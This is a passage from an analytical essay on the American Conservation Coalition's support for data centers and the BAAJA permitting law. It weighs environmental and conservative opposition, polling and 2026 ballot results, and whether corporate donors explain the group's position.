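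The Democratic sponsors, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, had to make the bill acceptable to a party that mostly distrusts the agencies now running the permit system. Democrats on their committees highlighted changes meant to restrain officials and restore some protections. ACC's published case contains little of this distrust of the executive branch.

Some supporters made almost the opposite argument to ACC's. According to Heatmap News, they said that BAAJA penalizes data centers by forcing them to protect other customers from higher electricity bills, a policy on which many Democrats had just won elections. ACC also wants data centers to pay their own costs, but as a condition of building more of them. The coalition's breadth is good evidence that BAAJA helps many kinds of project, but weaker evidence for ACC's argument about AI, because many of these groups would have wanted the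 bill even without AI data centers.

### Advice for companies, law for agencies

ACC relies on persuasion in its advice to data center companies about power, and Bolt's phrase "market-driven" suggests that it takes the same approach to land. On grid costs, however, ACC asked FERC for a binding rule. That goes further than the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, in which companies volunteer to pay for new power delivery and for the capacity reserved for them even if they don't use it.

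ACC asked for a binding rule, so it does not oppose regulating data centers in principle. But it also asked FERC to let developers who supply power on site choose their own technology. A developer could satisfy such a rule with gas turbines and ignore ACC's advice about nuclear, geothermal and storage. Recommending one source while permitting another is consistent, and free-market groups often do it, but the environmental benefit then depends on companies taking the advice.

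The table compares the group's recommendations with the law that ACC Action backed.

| ACC's recommendation | What BAAJA does | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers pay for the grid upgrades they cause | Includes a section on what they pay for the grid; Blum describes the aim as forcing them to pay for their own power | Close in aim |
| Data centers invest in nuclear, geothermal, or renewables with storage | Eases permits for several energy sources, including gas, and leaves the choice to the developer | Not required |
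| Developers build on brownfields and spare farmland | Leaves zoning to local governments and offers them technical advice | Not required |
| Agencies study less under NEPA, and fewer projects trigger a review | Limits study to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and exempts more projects | Close |
| Far more categorical exclusions, including for grid work on disturbed land | Widens their use, for example to put better wires on existing lines | Partial |
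| Limits and deadlines for lawsuits | Sets a 150-day deadline and stops courts from halting work over NEPA violations | Goes further |
| Easier federal approval of long transmission lines | Reduces states' power to delay certain interstate lines | Close, for those lines |
| Better technology for permitting | Sets deadlines for new permit data and software | Close |

BAAJA put much of ACC's advice about permits into law, along with some version of its position on grid costs, but not its advice about clean power and farmland. The law also changes wildlife consultation and states' power over water quality, neither of which was on the list ACC sent to the EPA administrator in 2025.

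ACC has a reasonable defense on land. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the vast majority of data centers are on private land, where states and local governments decide. A federal permitting law was therefore unlikely to direct them all to old factory sites. Congress could still have attached conditions to data centers on federal land, or reserved the fastest reviews for those that bring new clean power. Either measure would have fit the third step of ACC's argument, that a conservation group should influence how companies build, but favoring clean power would have conflicted with ACC's insistence on technology neutrality.

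According to Liu and colleagues, newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing data center development or on restrictions such as renewable energy requirements. ALEC, a network of conservative state legislators that drafts model policies, has already rejected outright bans and moratoria in its *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*. A renewable energy requirement is harder for ACC to judge than a pause, because it would make part of the group's own advice on power compulsory but would also take the choice of technology away from the developer.

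## The case against, from environmental groups and from conservatives

BAAJA, which speeds up both clean energy and fossil fuel projects, divided environmentalists, as NPR's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) reported. Wind and solar companies wanted the bill, while the Sierra Club, the National Wildlife Federation and many smaller groups fought it. Some opponents want to stop building data centers, at least for now. Others would accept data centers on certain conditions, but object to the bill because it weakens environmental review for every kind of project. ACC's advice to developers might satisfy people who want cleaner data centers, but it doesn't address the objections of those who want no data centers built.

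### The letter from 185 groups

On 13 October 2026, 185 organizations urged Congress to reject the bill in a letter titled *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026). The signers included Greenpeace USA and the Center for Biological Diversity, but also National Nurses United and the Consumer Federation of America. They called the bill "a massive power grab by Big Tech and the fossil fuel industry".

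The groups expect faster permits to lead mainly to new gas plants, because companies can build these quickly and utilities have strong financial reasons to build them. They point to the bill's provisions on behind-the-meter power, electricity generated at the customer's own site. By their reading, a gas plant built for a data center could sell its surplus to the grid, which would make it more profitable, and the limits on revoking permits could keep the plant running even if nobody builds the data center. ACC responds that nuclear plants, geothermal wells and power lines need faster permits too.

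The groups also say the bill takes away people's means of objecting. Local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements with data center developers, so residents may learn about a project too late to comment on a federal review or to meet BAAJA's 150-day deadline for a lawsuit. This is the letter's best point, because secrecy and strict deadlines do more damage together than separately. Supporters deny that the public loses anything. Todd Snitchler, who heads a trade association of power suppliers, said the bill would get infrastructure built "without weakening environmental protections" (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The bill may leave most pollution limits intact, but it does weaken the public's power to enforce NEPA.

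The groups concede that the bill limits how much other customers must pay for new transmission lines, but complain that it leaves out the wider costs of the electricity system, water supply and pollution. They cite an estimate by researchers at UC Riverside and Caltech that air pollution from AI computing could cause more than 1,500 premature deaths a year in the United States by 2030, and say the bill does nothing to tighten oversight of generators at data centers. Heinrich, one of the Democratic sponsors, replies that the bill will "make data centers pay their fair share of electricity and grid costs".

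Parts of the letter overstate the bill's effects. Its signers warned that even a future Congress that wanted to slow the buildout "would be barred from doing so", but any Congress can amend or repeal a law that an earlier one passed. They also wrote before the sponsors' November amendment, which lets agencies reopen permits on grounds of environmental harm. They said the bill would make it "virtually impossible to stop data centers", but three weeks later voters in several Ohio communities banned them.

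The Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), the press release accompanying the letter, quotes the climate writer Bill McKibben. He said it would be "highly ironic" if Congress responded to an election largely defined by opposition to data centers by making them easier to build.

### Tribal rights

The 185 groups objected that the bill weakens tribes' authority over water and their ability to challenge projects. *Permitting bill advances in Senate* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that the sponsors' amendment tried to address concerns about consulting tribes. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, still voted no. She said the final version ignored tribal input and changed the National Historic Preservation Act in ways that tribes across the country do not support.

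Cortez Masto's objection does not depend on data centers. She supports permitting reform in general and has backed proposals to make clean energy projects and grid upgrades easier to build, but she disputes that lowering energy costs requires any change to tribal sovereignty. ACC's published case for faster permits concentrates on energy and NEPA and does not adequately answer this objection.

### An earlier bill, for data centers alone

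Congress had considered a narrower measure in March 2026. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the Protect American AI Act (H.R. 8037), which would have protected data center permits from lawsuits over environmental reviews. According to Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*, the bill would have let a data center go ahead without a proper review, given opponents 90 days to challenge its permits, and limited which courts could hear a challenge and what remedies they could order.

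The House Judiciary Committee planned to take up the bill within two days of its submission. Earthjustice rallied more than 130 organizations to oppose it in less than 24 hours, and the committee pulled the bill hours after receiving their letter. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel* (2026) reported the delay on 26 March.

Earthjustice presents this as its own victory, but the bill also faced Republican opposition. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, said he would vote against it "because no industry deserves special treatment under the law". The Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026) described early divisions in the party over streamlining data centers. It is hard to tell whether the letter or the lack of Republican votes mattered more.

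Like Baumgartner's failed bill, BAAJA sets a deadline for NEPA lawsuits (150 days instead of 90) and limits what a court can do for a challenger who wins. An Earthjustice lawyer said of the earlier bill that a law "means nothing more than the paper it's on if you cannot enforce it", and the same complaint applies to BAAJA. Massie's complaint doesn't apply, because BAAJA treats pipelines, power lines and dams the same way as data centers. That breadth attracted supporters with no interest in data centers and probably helped BAAJA succeed where the earlier bill had failed.

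### A moratorium or conditions

In *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (March 2026), the environmental group Food & Water Watch calls for an immediate halt to new data centers until the country has rules that fully address their harms. More than 230 groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, had already demanded a national moratorium in December 2025 (Milman, *More than 200 environmental groups demand halt to new US data centers*, 2025).

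Environmental groups argue that data centers add demand for electricity faster than utilities can add clean power, so utilities build gas plants and keep old coal plants open. Food & Water Watch cites a Reuters finding about PJM, the grid operator for an area from Washington to Chicago. In 2025, plant owners there postponed or cancelled 60% of the scheduled retirements of oil, gas and coal plants.

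Food & Water Watch calls the usual answer, that data centers should bring their own power, a "delusion". A solar farm that supplies a data center could have supplied the grid instead and allowed a fossil fuel plant to close. An existing power plant that leaves the grid to serve a data center also stops paying for the wires that connected it, and other customers must cover the cost. Food & Water Watch also rejects nuclear power as dangerous and expensive. Even a developer who followed ACC's advice on energy would therefore not satisfy the group.

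The point about existing power plants is sound, but the one about solar farms holds only if the farms would have been built anyway. A data center whose money gets a new farm built isn't taking clean power from anyone else. Rhodium's researchers relied on this distinction when they gave their highest scores to data centers that pay for new plants.

Food & Water Watch also objects to AI itself, citing harms that include lost jobs, deepfake videos, chatbots that endanger children, and a stock market bubble. A moratorium that lasts until Congress has dealt with all of these could last a very long time and might differ little from a ban in practice. Other proposals are narrower. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year pause that applies only to large data centers. In Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has introduced a national moratorium bill with the support of several other Democrats.

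People who want to keep building reply that a pause would help China. Power the Future quotes Interior Secretary Doug Burgum calling opposition to the buildout a "surrender". Trump focuses more on money, saying that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a large data center for the jobs and taxes, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026). Construction unions agree with him, and their members often attend council meetings to answer complaints.

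The Sierra Club asks for less than a moratorium. Newsroom America's *Sierra Club Warns Gas-Powered Data Centers Could Erase Years of Climate Progress* (2026) summarizes a report in which the club asks state regulators to keep energy affordable, require clean power for existing data centers and make them accountable to their communities. Earthjustice wants data centers to disclose and reduce their impacts, pay for their electricity and run on clean energy. Both groups still opposed BAAJA. The Sierra Club's executive director, Loren Blackford, called it "a deeply flawed bill that furthers the buildout of fossil fuels".

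Much of this overlaps with what ACC recommends. The main difference is that the Sierra Club wants regulators to require clean power, while ACC would let developers choose their power source.

Environmental groups have something to gain from opposing data centers. The country's biggest environmental organizations took up the cause after 18 months of defeats under Trump, and SEJ's *'A Better Way To Be Relevant'*, a news digest for environmental journalists, calls it "a new rallying cause — and fundraising pitch". That incentive doesn't make their objections wrong, just as company money would not by itself make ACC wrong.

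### Conservatives against data centers

ACC can dismiss a letter from Greenpeace more easily than complaints from Republicans, because it exists to persuade Republicans. The Texas Tribune counted at least 82 data centers planned or under construction in Texas House districts that voted for Trump and elected a Republican representative in 2024, nearly 60% of the state's total. The people who live near these projects are therefore often the rural conservatives ACC wants to reach.

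Rena Schroeder, 62, lives on a ranch in Falls County and cast her first presidential vote for Ronald Reagan. After learning that a data center for OpenAI was going up south of her property, she went to a Republican precinct meeting in March 2026 and suggested proposing a data center ban at the state convention, which sets the party's priorities. The others told her to propose regulations instead. She refused and quit the party.

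Schroeder had also run in a Republican primary for the state senate and lost by a wide margin to David Cook. Cook agrees with Trump that data centers are critical to national security, but he wants counties to be able to pass moratoriums on building them. The precinct meeting was therefore only a partial defeat for opponents. Schroeder's neighbors rejected a ban but, like Cook, were willing to ask for regulation.

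Local control is the most common demand among these Republicans. Matt Sebesta, who runs Brazoria County, told angry residents in March that the county could refuse a tax break for a 620-megawatt data center but had almost no other way to stop it. State representative Cody Vasut has promised another bill to give counties more power over large developments. Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from Houston, wants statewide rules instead. He said "Stuff would never get built" if 254 counties and 1,000 cities all gave different answers.

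BAAJA doesn't settle this dispute because it doesn't change local zoning. It matters more to conservatives who object to the infrastructure around a data center. Wes Virdell, a deeply conservative state representative, said his constituents feared that new high-voltage lines would "destroy the Hill Country". BAAJA makes certain interstate lines easier to approve, which ACC regards as one of its main benefits.

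Property rights are harder to apply. Tom DeWeese, president of the American Policy Center, argues that homeowners have a right to protect their property from constant noise and falling values, and complains that officials use nondisclosure agreements to hide projects. Rasley's *APC Call to Action*, published on the website Conservative HQ in August 2026, carried the appeal. But a ban would restrict the property rights of a farmer who wants to sell to a data center company, so conservatives who defend property rights have to decide whether to put the seller's or the neighbors' first.

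Schroeder objects because she wants to leave her land to her daughter, and she asks where the grandchildren of rural Texans will go. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, answers such worries by pointing to local revenue. He told Texas legislators that data centers in Virginia give back $26 for every dollar they cost in services. That is a good return for a county budget, but it doesn't compensate neighbors who lose their well water.

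Conservatives and environmentalists are closest to agreement on water. Helen Kerwin, a Republican state representative from rural Glen Rose, asked Governor Greg Abbott for an "IMMEDIATE PAUSE" on large data centers while the state studied its water and power supplies. She later said she did not want to stop the data centers, and added, "The word 'regulation' scares me, as a grassroots conservative." In New Mexico, the Center for Biological Diversity challenged the state's approval of wells for Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water rights lawyer running for county commission as a Republican, said farmers and ranchers there were worried about their water too. In a Texas advertising campaign, the industry replies that new technology lets data centers use "minimal water".

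Conservatives also complain about electricity bills and tax breaks. The free-market blog MasterResource replies that power prices in Virginia and Texas, the two states with the most data centers, rose more slowly than inflation between 2019 and 2024. That is weak evidence of how the much larger data centers now under construction will affect prices. Abbott, who had promoted Texas as the center of the AI industry, ordered regulators in 2026 to protect Texans from higher bills and promised to end the industry's sales tax exemption.

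Many of these complaints stem from distrust of large technology companies. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* quotes the broadcaster Tucker Carlson objecting that "I can't have electricity or water because the machines need it". Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican in the House, said that "billion-dollar corporations" should never override a community's residents, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. DeWeese goes much further and claims, without offering evidence, that companies need data centers to collect surveillance footage and control people's lives. Kate Goodrich, a lobbyist for data centers in Texas, attributes the resistance to fear of new technology and sees "a need for education", though people who understand a project may still not want to live beside it.

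### Hawley's vote

Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republican senators to vote against BAAJA. Edwards and the Associated Press both report the votes but don't include either senator's reasons.

Hawley's record suggests that he opposed BAAJA because it would help supply data centers with power. In February 2026, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power sources so that other customers don't pay for them, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026). The week before the BAAJA vote, he urged Republican senators to act on data centers before they lost their majority, and his plans included a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*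 (2026). But BAAJA was nearly 500 pages long, and he may have objected to something else in it.

The GRID Act would not satisfy many environmental groups. It addresses electricity bills by moving data centers onto their own power supplies, which often run on gas. Food & Water Watch calls this arrangement a delusion. Conservatives and environmentalists can agree to block a data center without agreeing on what would make one acceptable.

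### How widespread the opposition is

In September, Corona (2026) wrote in *Gas, solar, and tech companies all want this bill* that permitting reform was popular in Washington but that helping data centers was "toxic" with voters. Polls support the claim about voters. A Quinnipiac poll in March found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. Gallup found that about 70% opposed local construction, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, according to *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, a June Grist article by Teirstein and Yoder. The article doesn't give Gallup's exact question or sample size.

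Teirstein and Yoder also cite survey data in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Surprisingly, the more conservative group is closer to the Democrats. The figures also imply that between 44% and 53% of all Republicans were opposed, at least ten points below Gallup's 63%. Together, the polls suggest that about half of Republicans or more would object to a data center nearby, but Gallup's figure may be too high.

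All of these questions are about people's own area. Someone can oppose a data center near their home and still want the country to build more of them, so the results only weakly support a national moratorium.

Teirstein and Yoder report that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion were stalled or blocked in the first three months of 2026. The dollar total, like Power the Future's $98 billion for an earlier quarter, is hard to interpret because a stalled project may still go ahead. But the number of projects undercuts DeWeese's claim that citizens have stopped or paused more than half of all proposed data centers. More than 800 local groups are fighting roughly 1,500 planned data centers; 75 is 5% of those, and four such quarters would bring the share to only 20%.

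The best evidence comes from the ballot measures of 3 November 2026. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local questions and favored limits in 40, according to the count in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). The table groups the results listed in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Measure | Number | States | Result |
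|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
| Partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
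| Rezoning or another step that would help a data center | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada | Defeated |
| Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trump won that state comfortably in 2024, so these votes can't all have come from Democrats. But data center questions tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project, so the results may overstate opposition in the rest of the country. Nine of the 40 results have no legal force.

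Conservative opposition to data centers may not last. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Grist that the fight resembled the early campaign against fracking. Many Republicans were "up in arms" about fracking at first, but then the issue became partisan, and only five states have banned it.

### Did data centers flip races?

Green writes that a "green wave against data centers" helped flip "a number of key races". The clearest example is Michigan's 7th District, which includes Lansing and the surrounding countryside. Will Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, defeated the Republican incumbent, Tom Barrett. Johnson (2026) writes in *Incoming Congressman*, on the activist site Hill Heat, that opposition to data centers became Lawrence's top issue. Lawrence supports a federal moratorium and has called passing BAAJA after the election "a terrible mistake".

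Lawrence also warned supporters of clean energy that voters in his district see transmission lines carrying power to data centers and turn against both the lines and clean energy. If that happens elsewhere, ACC's support for data centers could make it harder to build the transmission lines the group wants.

Other reporters make claims like Green's. The Associated Press reported that anger over data centers and electricity prices "helped usher in a wave of Democrats". Fortune (2025) had written much the same about the 2025 elections in Virginia and Georgia.

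However, Democrats gained ground almost everywhere in 2026. By 5 November they had added a net 262 state legislative seats and made gains in 54 chambers across 33 states, while Republicans had not made gains in any. A president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and the war with Iran had pushed up prices. A swing that large would have flipped many seats even if data centers had not been an issue. Michigan's 7th district was likely one of them, because Republicans had taken it from Democrats only two years earlier.

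Showing that data centers flipped races would require comparing the swing in districts with disputed projects to the swing in similar districts without them. Green's weaker claim, that data centers helped, is plausible for Michigan's 7th and probably for other races where candidates campaigned on the issue. But Lawrence's voters were also choosing a party in a bad year for Republicans, while the Ohioans who approved bans were voting only on data centers.

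## Does company money explain the group's position?

Amazon, Anthropic, ExxonMobil and Continental Resources fund ACC and stand to gain from data centers, which ACC now supports. The money may explain that support, as readers of Green's article might infer, but the facts would look the same if the companies had picked a group that already agreed with them. Each explanation predicts something different about dates and behavior.

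| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Company money changed ACC's position | ACC's views shift after the companies start giving, and it avoids opposing their interests |
| ACC already favored markets and building | ACC supports faster permits and more energy before the companies give, then extends the same view to data centers |
| Companies chose a group that agreed with them | ACC takes its position first and the gifts come later |
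| ACC followed the Trump administration | ACC's views shift after January 2025 and match the administration's even on matters the companies don't care about |

More than one of these explanations can be true, since a group that has always supported building things is the kind that a company with something to build would choose to fund.

### What ACC wanted before 2025

ACC supported faster permits before it supported data centers. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks nonprofits, describes two versions of the group's platform in its profile *American Conservation Coalition (ACC)*. In 2020, ACC wanted a shift to nuclear, hydropower, wind and solar, with natural gas as a "transition fuel". By 2024, it wanted simpler nuclear regulation and looser rules for energy in general, including mining and gas extraction. ACC Action (2025) reported in its 2024 tax return that it had advocated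 for permitting reform and held meetings in Congress to support the ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear licensing.

Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it cannot have influenced the 2020 platform. The other three companies could have, but Green gives no dates for their gifts. The platform did move toward gas between 2020 and 2024, and some energy money had reached ACC by then, for example through Chris Wright's fundraiser. Grantable's *American Conservation Coalition Inc*, which draws on nonprofits' tax filings, lists a $50,000 grant in 2024 from "American Exploration and Production", probably the trade council of US oil and gas producers. The political action committee of Invenergy, which builds wind, solar and gas plants, gave ACC's own committee $2,000 that year, according to ProPublica's *PAC Contributions to American Conservation Coalition Pac (Acc Pac)*. Both sums are small, and neither donor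 is on Green's list.

ACC's interest in data centers goes back at least to April 2025, when it announced its campus tour at the Powering AI summit. A month later, the American Conservation Coalition (2025) told members that it had "submitted recommendations on AI energy demand". Green dates the group's open support for data centers to the year before November 2026, but ACC had been working on how to power them for at least six months before that year began. The critics' explanation can be right only if the first company gifts came before the spring of 2025, or at least before ACC settled on its position.

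The timing also fits the Trump administration's arrival in January 2025. There is separate evidence that ACC Action was willing to work from the administration's agenda. ACC Action's *Reflections on Real Progress This Year* describes the group helping to draft the PATRIOT Parks Act, which would write into law a Trump order charging foreign visitors extra at national parks. None of Green's four companies has an obvious stake in park fees, so their money is an unlikely reason for the group's work on the bill. But ACC does not always follow the administration. It still recommends renewables with storage to data center developers, although the administration has obstructed wind and solar projects.

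It is harder to judge whether ACC has ever opposed a funder's interest. ACC asked FERC for a rule on grid costs that would cost a company like Amazon money, but it also asked for ways to reduce that cost. Its 2026 advice to developers left out gas, an omission that does not help ExxonMobil or Continental, but its 2025 advice to the EPA put gas first. Neither case was a fight against a bill or project that one of the four companies wanted, and ACC's public record on data centers does not seem to contain one.

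Company money therefore does not adequately explain ACC's support for permitting reform. It could explain the group's newer support for data centers, as could the administration's influence or ACC's older views.

### Revenue by year

ACC has grown quickly, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *American Conservation Coalition Inc* and ProPublica's *American Conservation Coalition Action Inc*.

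| Year | ACC revenue | Change | ACC Action revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $149,350 | | $224,043 |
| 2019 | $324,605 | +117% | $235,124 |
| 2020 | $1,434,657 | +342% | $400,347 |
| 2021 | $1,663,512 | +16% | $400,368 |
| 2022 | $2,223,553 | +34% | $215,181 |
| 2023 | $4,819,045 | +117% | $303,130 |
| 2024 | $5,070,918 | +5% | $1,226,913 |
| 2025 | $7,424,795 | +46% | No figure yet |

The 2025 figure is the critics' strongest evidence. ACC took in $2.35 million more in the year it took up data centers than in the year before, and technology and gas companies could have supplied much of the increase. But the return does not identify the donors, and a conservative group with friends in the cabinet would have attracted more money that year whatever its position on AI, because Republicans had just won control of Washington.

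ACC's revenue had also more than doubled in 2023, before the group took up data centers. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave it $1.4 million that year, equal to more than half of the increase. Such foundations manage money for individual donors, who can stay anonymous. The original donor may have made a fortune in technology, but Grantable lists the grant's purpose only as "Environment".

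More is public about ACC's funding in 2024. The grants Grantable lists for that year total about $3.1 million, or 61% of ACC's revenue. Other donors, including any company that gave directly, contributed at most about $2 million. The known grantmakers include the Rockefeller, Mott and Packard foundations, Bill Gates's Breakthrough Energy and the conservative Bradley Foundation. The 2040 Foundation gave $245,000 to promote awareness of methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas.

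Most of these donors are environmental funders, yet they funded a group that wanted looser rules for gas extraction. If ACC had adopted its donors' views, it should have favored stricter rules. But this evidence is incomplete because nearly 40% of the 2024 money has no publicly known source, and gas companies could have supplied some of it.

Some conservatives have made the opposite accusation from Green's. InfluenceWatch stresses ACC's "financial and advisory board ties to left-of-center environmentalist groups" and quotes a 2021 post on the free-market blog MasterResource that called the group's approach "EcoStatism". Collin O'Mara, then head of the National Wildlife Federation, sat on ACC Action's board in 2024, and the federation later fought BAAJA. A selective list of ACC's donors and directors can make it look like a front for either side.

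### What donors can keep private

ACC and ACC Action each file a Form 990, a public yearly tax return that covers revenue, spending and executives' pay. Donors are listed separately on Schedule B, but the public copy omits their names.

ACC Action has to list every donor who gives it $5,000 or more in a year. Since 2020, however, a 501(c)(4) like ACC Action has not had to give donors' names even to the tax authorities, although it must keep them in its own records. In 2024, 16 donors gave between $25,000 and $200,000 each, for a total of $1,225,000, and all other contributions came to $1,666. ACC Action describes itself as mobilizing young conservatives, but it depended almost entirely on those 16 donors that year. Any of Green's four companies could be among them.

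A charity with broad public support has to report only donors who give at least 2% of its total contributions. For ACC in 2025, that was about $146,000. If ACC qualifies for this rule, a company could have given it $140,000 that year without appearing even on the confidential donor list.

Lists of event sponsors name companies but rarely give amounts. The American Conservation Coalition (ACC) called Ascent Resources the "keynote sponsor" of its Ohio State event, which indicates the company's rank among sponsors but not how much it paid. ACC also said Google took part, which could mean that Google paid, sent a speaker or both. The Hamm Institute co-hosted the event, so some of the money may have gone there. ACC's 2025 return shows no income from programs or fundraising events, so any sponsorship fees it received are probably included in its $7.3 million of contributions.

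The political action committee has to disclose the most. ACC PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers 1 April to 3 June, when the committee raised $11,030. Danielle Franz, ACC's chief executive, and Chris Barnard, its president, gave $5,000 each. The committee had raised another $773,479 from January through March, and its first-quarter report should identify those donors. Most of the money went into an account for independent election spending, which can legally accept unlimited sums from companies.

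However, a donor can avoid appearing in those reports by giving to ACC Action first. ACC Action gave the committee $185,000 in 2024, almost half of the roughly $407,000 the committee raised for that election. The committee had to name ACC Action as the source, but not ACC Action's own donors.

### How much is $300,000?

Green says the two organizations spent $300,000 on lobbying. That is 4.0% of ACC's 2025 revenue, or 24% of ACC Action's 2024 revenue, the latest figure available. Which percentage matters depends on who spent the money, but Green doesn't say how much each organization spent or give BAAJA's share.

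The charity could legally have spent all of it on lobbying. Under an optional test in section 501(h) of the tax code, a charity's lobbying limit depends on its total spending, and ACC's 2025 budget would have allowed about $469,000. ACC does lobby in its own name. ProPublica's *Lobbying by American Conservation Coalition* lists an outside lobbyist, Mitch Butler, who once worked at the Interior Department and the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

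ACC Action could have paid for the lobbying without any new gifts. It spent half of what it raised in 2024 and ended the year with $703,152, more than twice what the lobbying cost. Money from AI companies in 2025 or 2026 may have helped, but the lobbying does not prove that it did.

Federal lobbying reports don't name the donors who paid for the lobbying either. Filers round their totals to the nearest $10,000. Groups that use the tax code's definition of lobbying also include work on state laws and appeals to the public, so their totals are hard to compare with those of other groups.

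ACC's spending was also a small part of a large campaign. *Who is lobbying Congress on permitting reform?* (Cama, 2026) reports that hundreds of companies and groups had tried to influence the talks. Google hired a lobbying firm to do so in 2025. Technology companies could reach Congress without ACC's help, so a company that paid ACC was more likely buying the support of a conservation group that Republicans trust.

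### An open industry lobby

The AI Infrastructure Coalition is a useful comparison because it is clear whom it represents. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, ExxonMobil, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the renewable energy developer NextEra, according to an article by Joseph Romm for Moms Clean Air Force, which campaigns against data center pollution. The co-chairs are Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana, and Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator from Arizona. One of the coalition's goals is to resist growing scrutiny of the industry.

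ExxonMobil has a direct commercial reason to belong. In December 2024 it announced plans to design large gas-fired power plants for data centers, and in October 2025 its chief executive told investors that the company was talking to most of the biggest data center companies. This supports Green's description of ExxonMobil as a company that gains from the buildout. It also shows that ExxonMobil's interest in data centers was public before ACC's.

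Company interests explain the coalition's position because its members are companies. ACC, by contrast, had a platform, members and environmental funders for years before it took up data centers, so drawing the same conclusion about ACC would require evidence that something changed when companies began funding it.

### Who funds the opponents?

Power the Future, the pro-fossil-fuel group, makes the same kind of argument as Green, but about the other side. Its *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) claims that wealthy donors finance a national campaign disguised as local protest. The report traces $9.5 million from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss's foundation to the New Venture Fund in 2019, and $100,000 from that fund to the Sierra Club Foundation in 2023. The Sixteen Thirty Fund, part of the same nonprofit network, gave the Sierra Club $3.84 million in 2024.

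The timing also weakens this argument. Wyss's foundation made its grant six years before Food & Water Watch became the first national organization to call for a full moratorium, in October 2025. The New Venture Fund supported 823 US organizations in 2023 alone, so even money known to have entered the fund can't be clearly traced to a recipient. Fox News, in a sympathetic article about Power the Future's request for a congressional investigation, noted that it was unclear whether donors had given the money to oppose data centers.

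Power the Future's method would also wrongly identify ACC as an opponent of data centers, because ACC received money from the same network. Power the Future counts the Windward Fund as part of that network, and Windward gave ACC $195,000 in 2023 and 2024, almost twice what the New Venture Fund gave the Sierra Club Foundation in the grant above.

Power the Future's report is more convincing about organization than about money. National groups clearly help local campaigns. A Food & Water Watch organizer told Wired that New York's moratorium bill was "our idea", and the Sierra Club in Georgia gives activists ready-made talking points and emails. But the report concedes that the residents at town halls are real and that their worries about water and electricity bills are legitimate. The report is also right that Food & Water Watch hides its donors. The group received $8.25 million through two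 community foundations in 2023, and the people who gave that money are anonymous, as are ACC Action's 16 donors.

The claim about foreign money is better documented for Wyss than for China. Wyss is Swiss, and his foundation's grants are on public tax returns. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May 2026 that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money", and the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed that two Utah organizations were working for the Chinese government against his data center, which both denied. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found little evidence for such a campaign. One of the organizations, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's claim of millions from the Chinese Communist Party.

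In the one real operation, a group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm for provincial governments, used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. OpenAI banned the accounts. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said that "The debate existed already" and that there were no signs the operation had succeeded. OpenAI needs data centers and would benefit if people distrusted opponents of data centers, so its finding is more credible than a similar one from an environmental group. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much", though he could not rule out secret payments.

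### Technology money in other green groups

Environmental groups on the left take technology money too. In *Big Green + Big Tech = Bigger Environmental Racism*, Rogers-Wright says Google gave the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) about $2.5 million over three years, plus advertising worth about $5.3 million. NRDC later supported reopening an Iowa nuclear plant to power a Google data center, the first time it had backed an individual nuclear plant. Rogers-Wright attributes that support to money.

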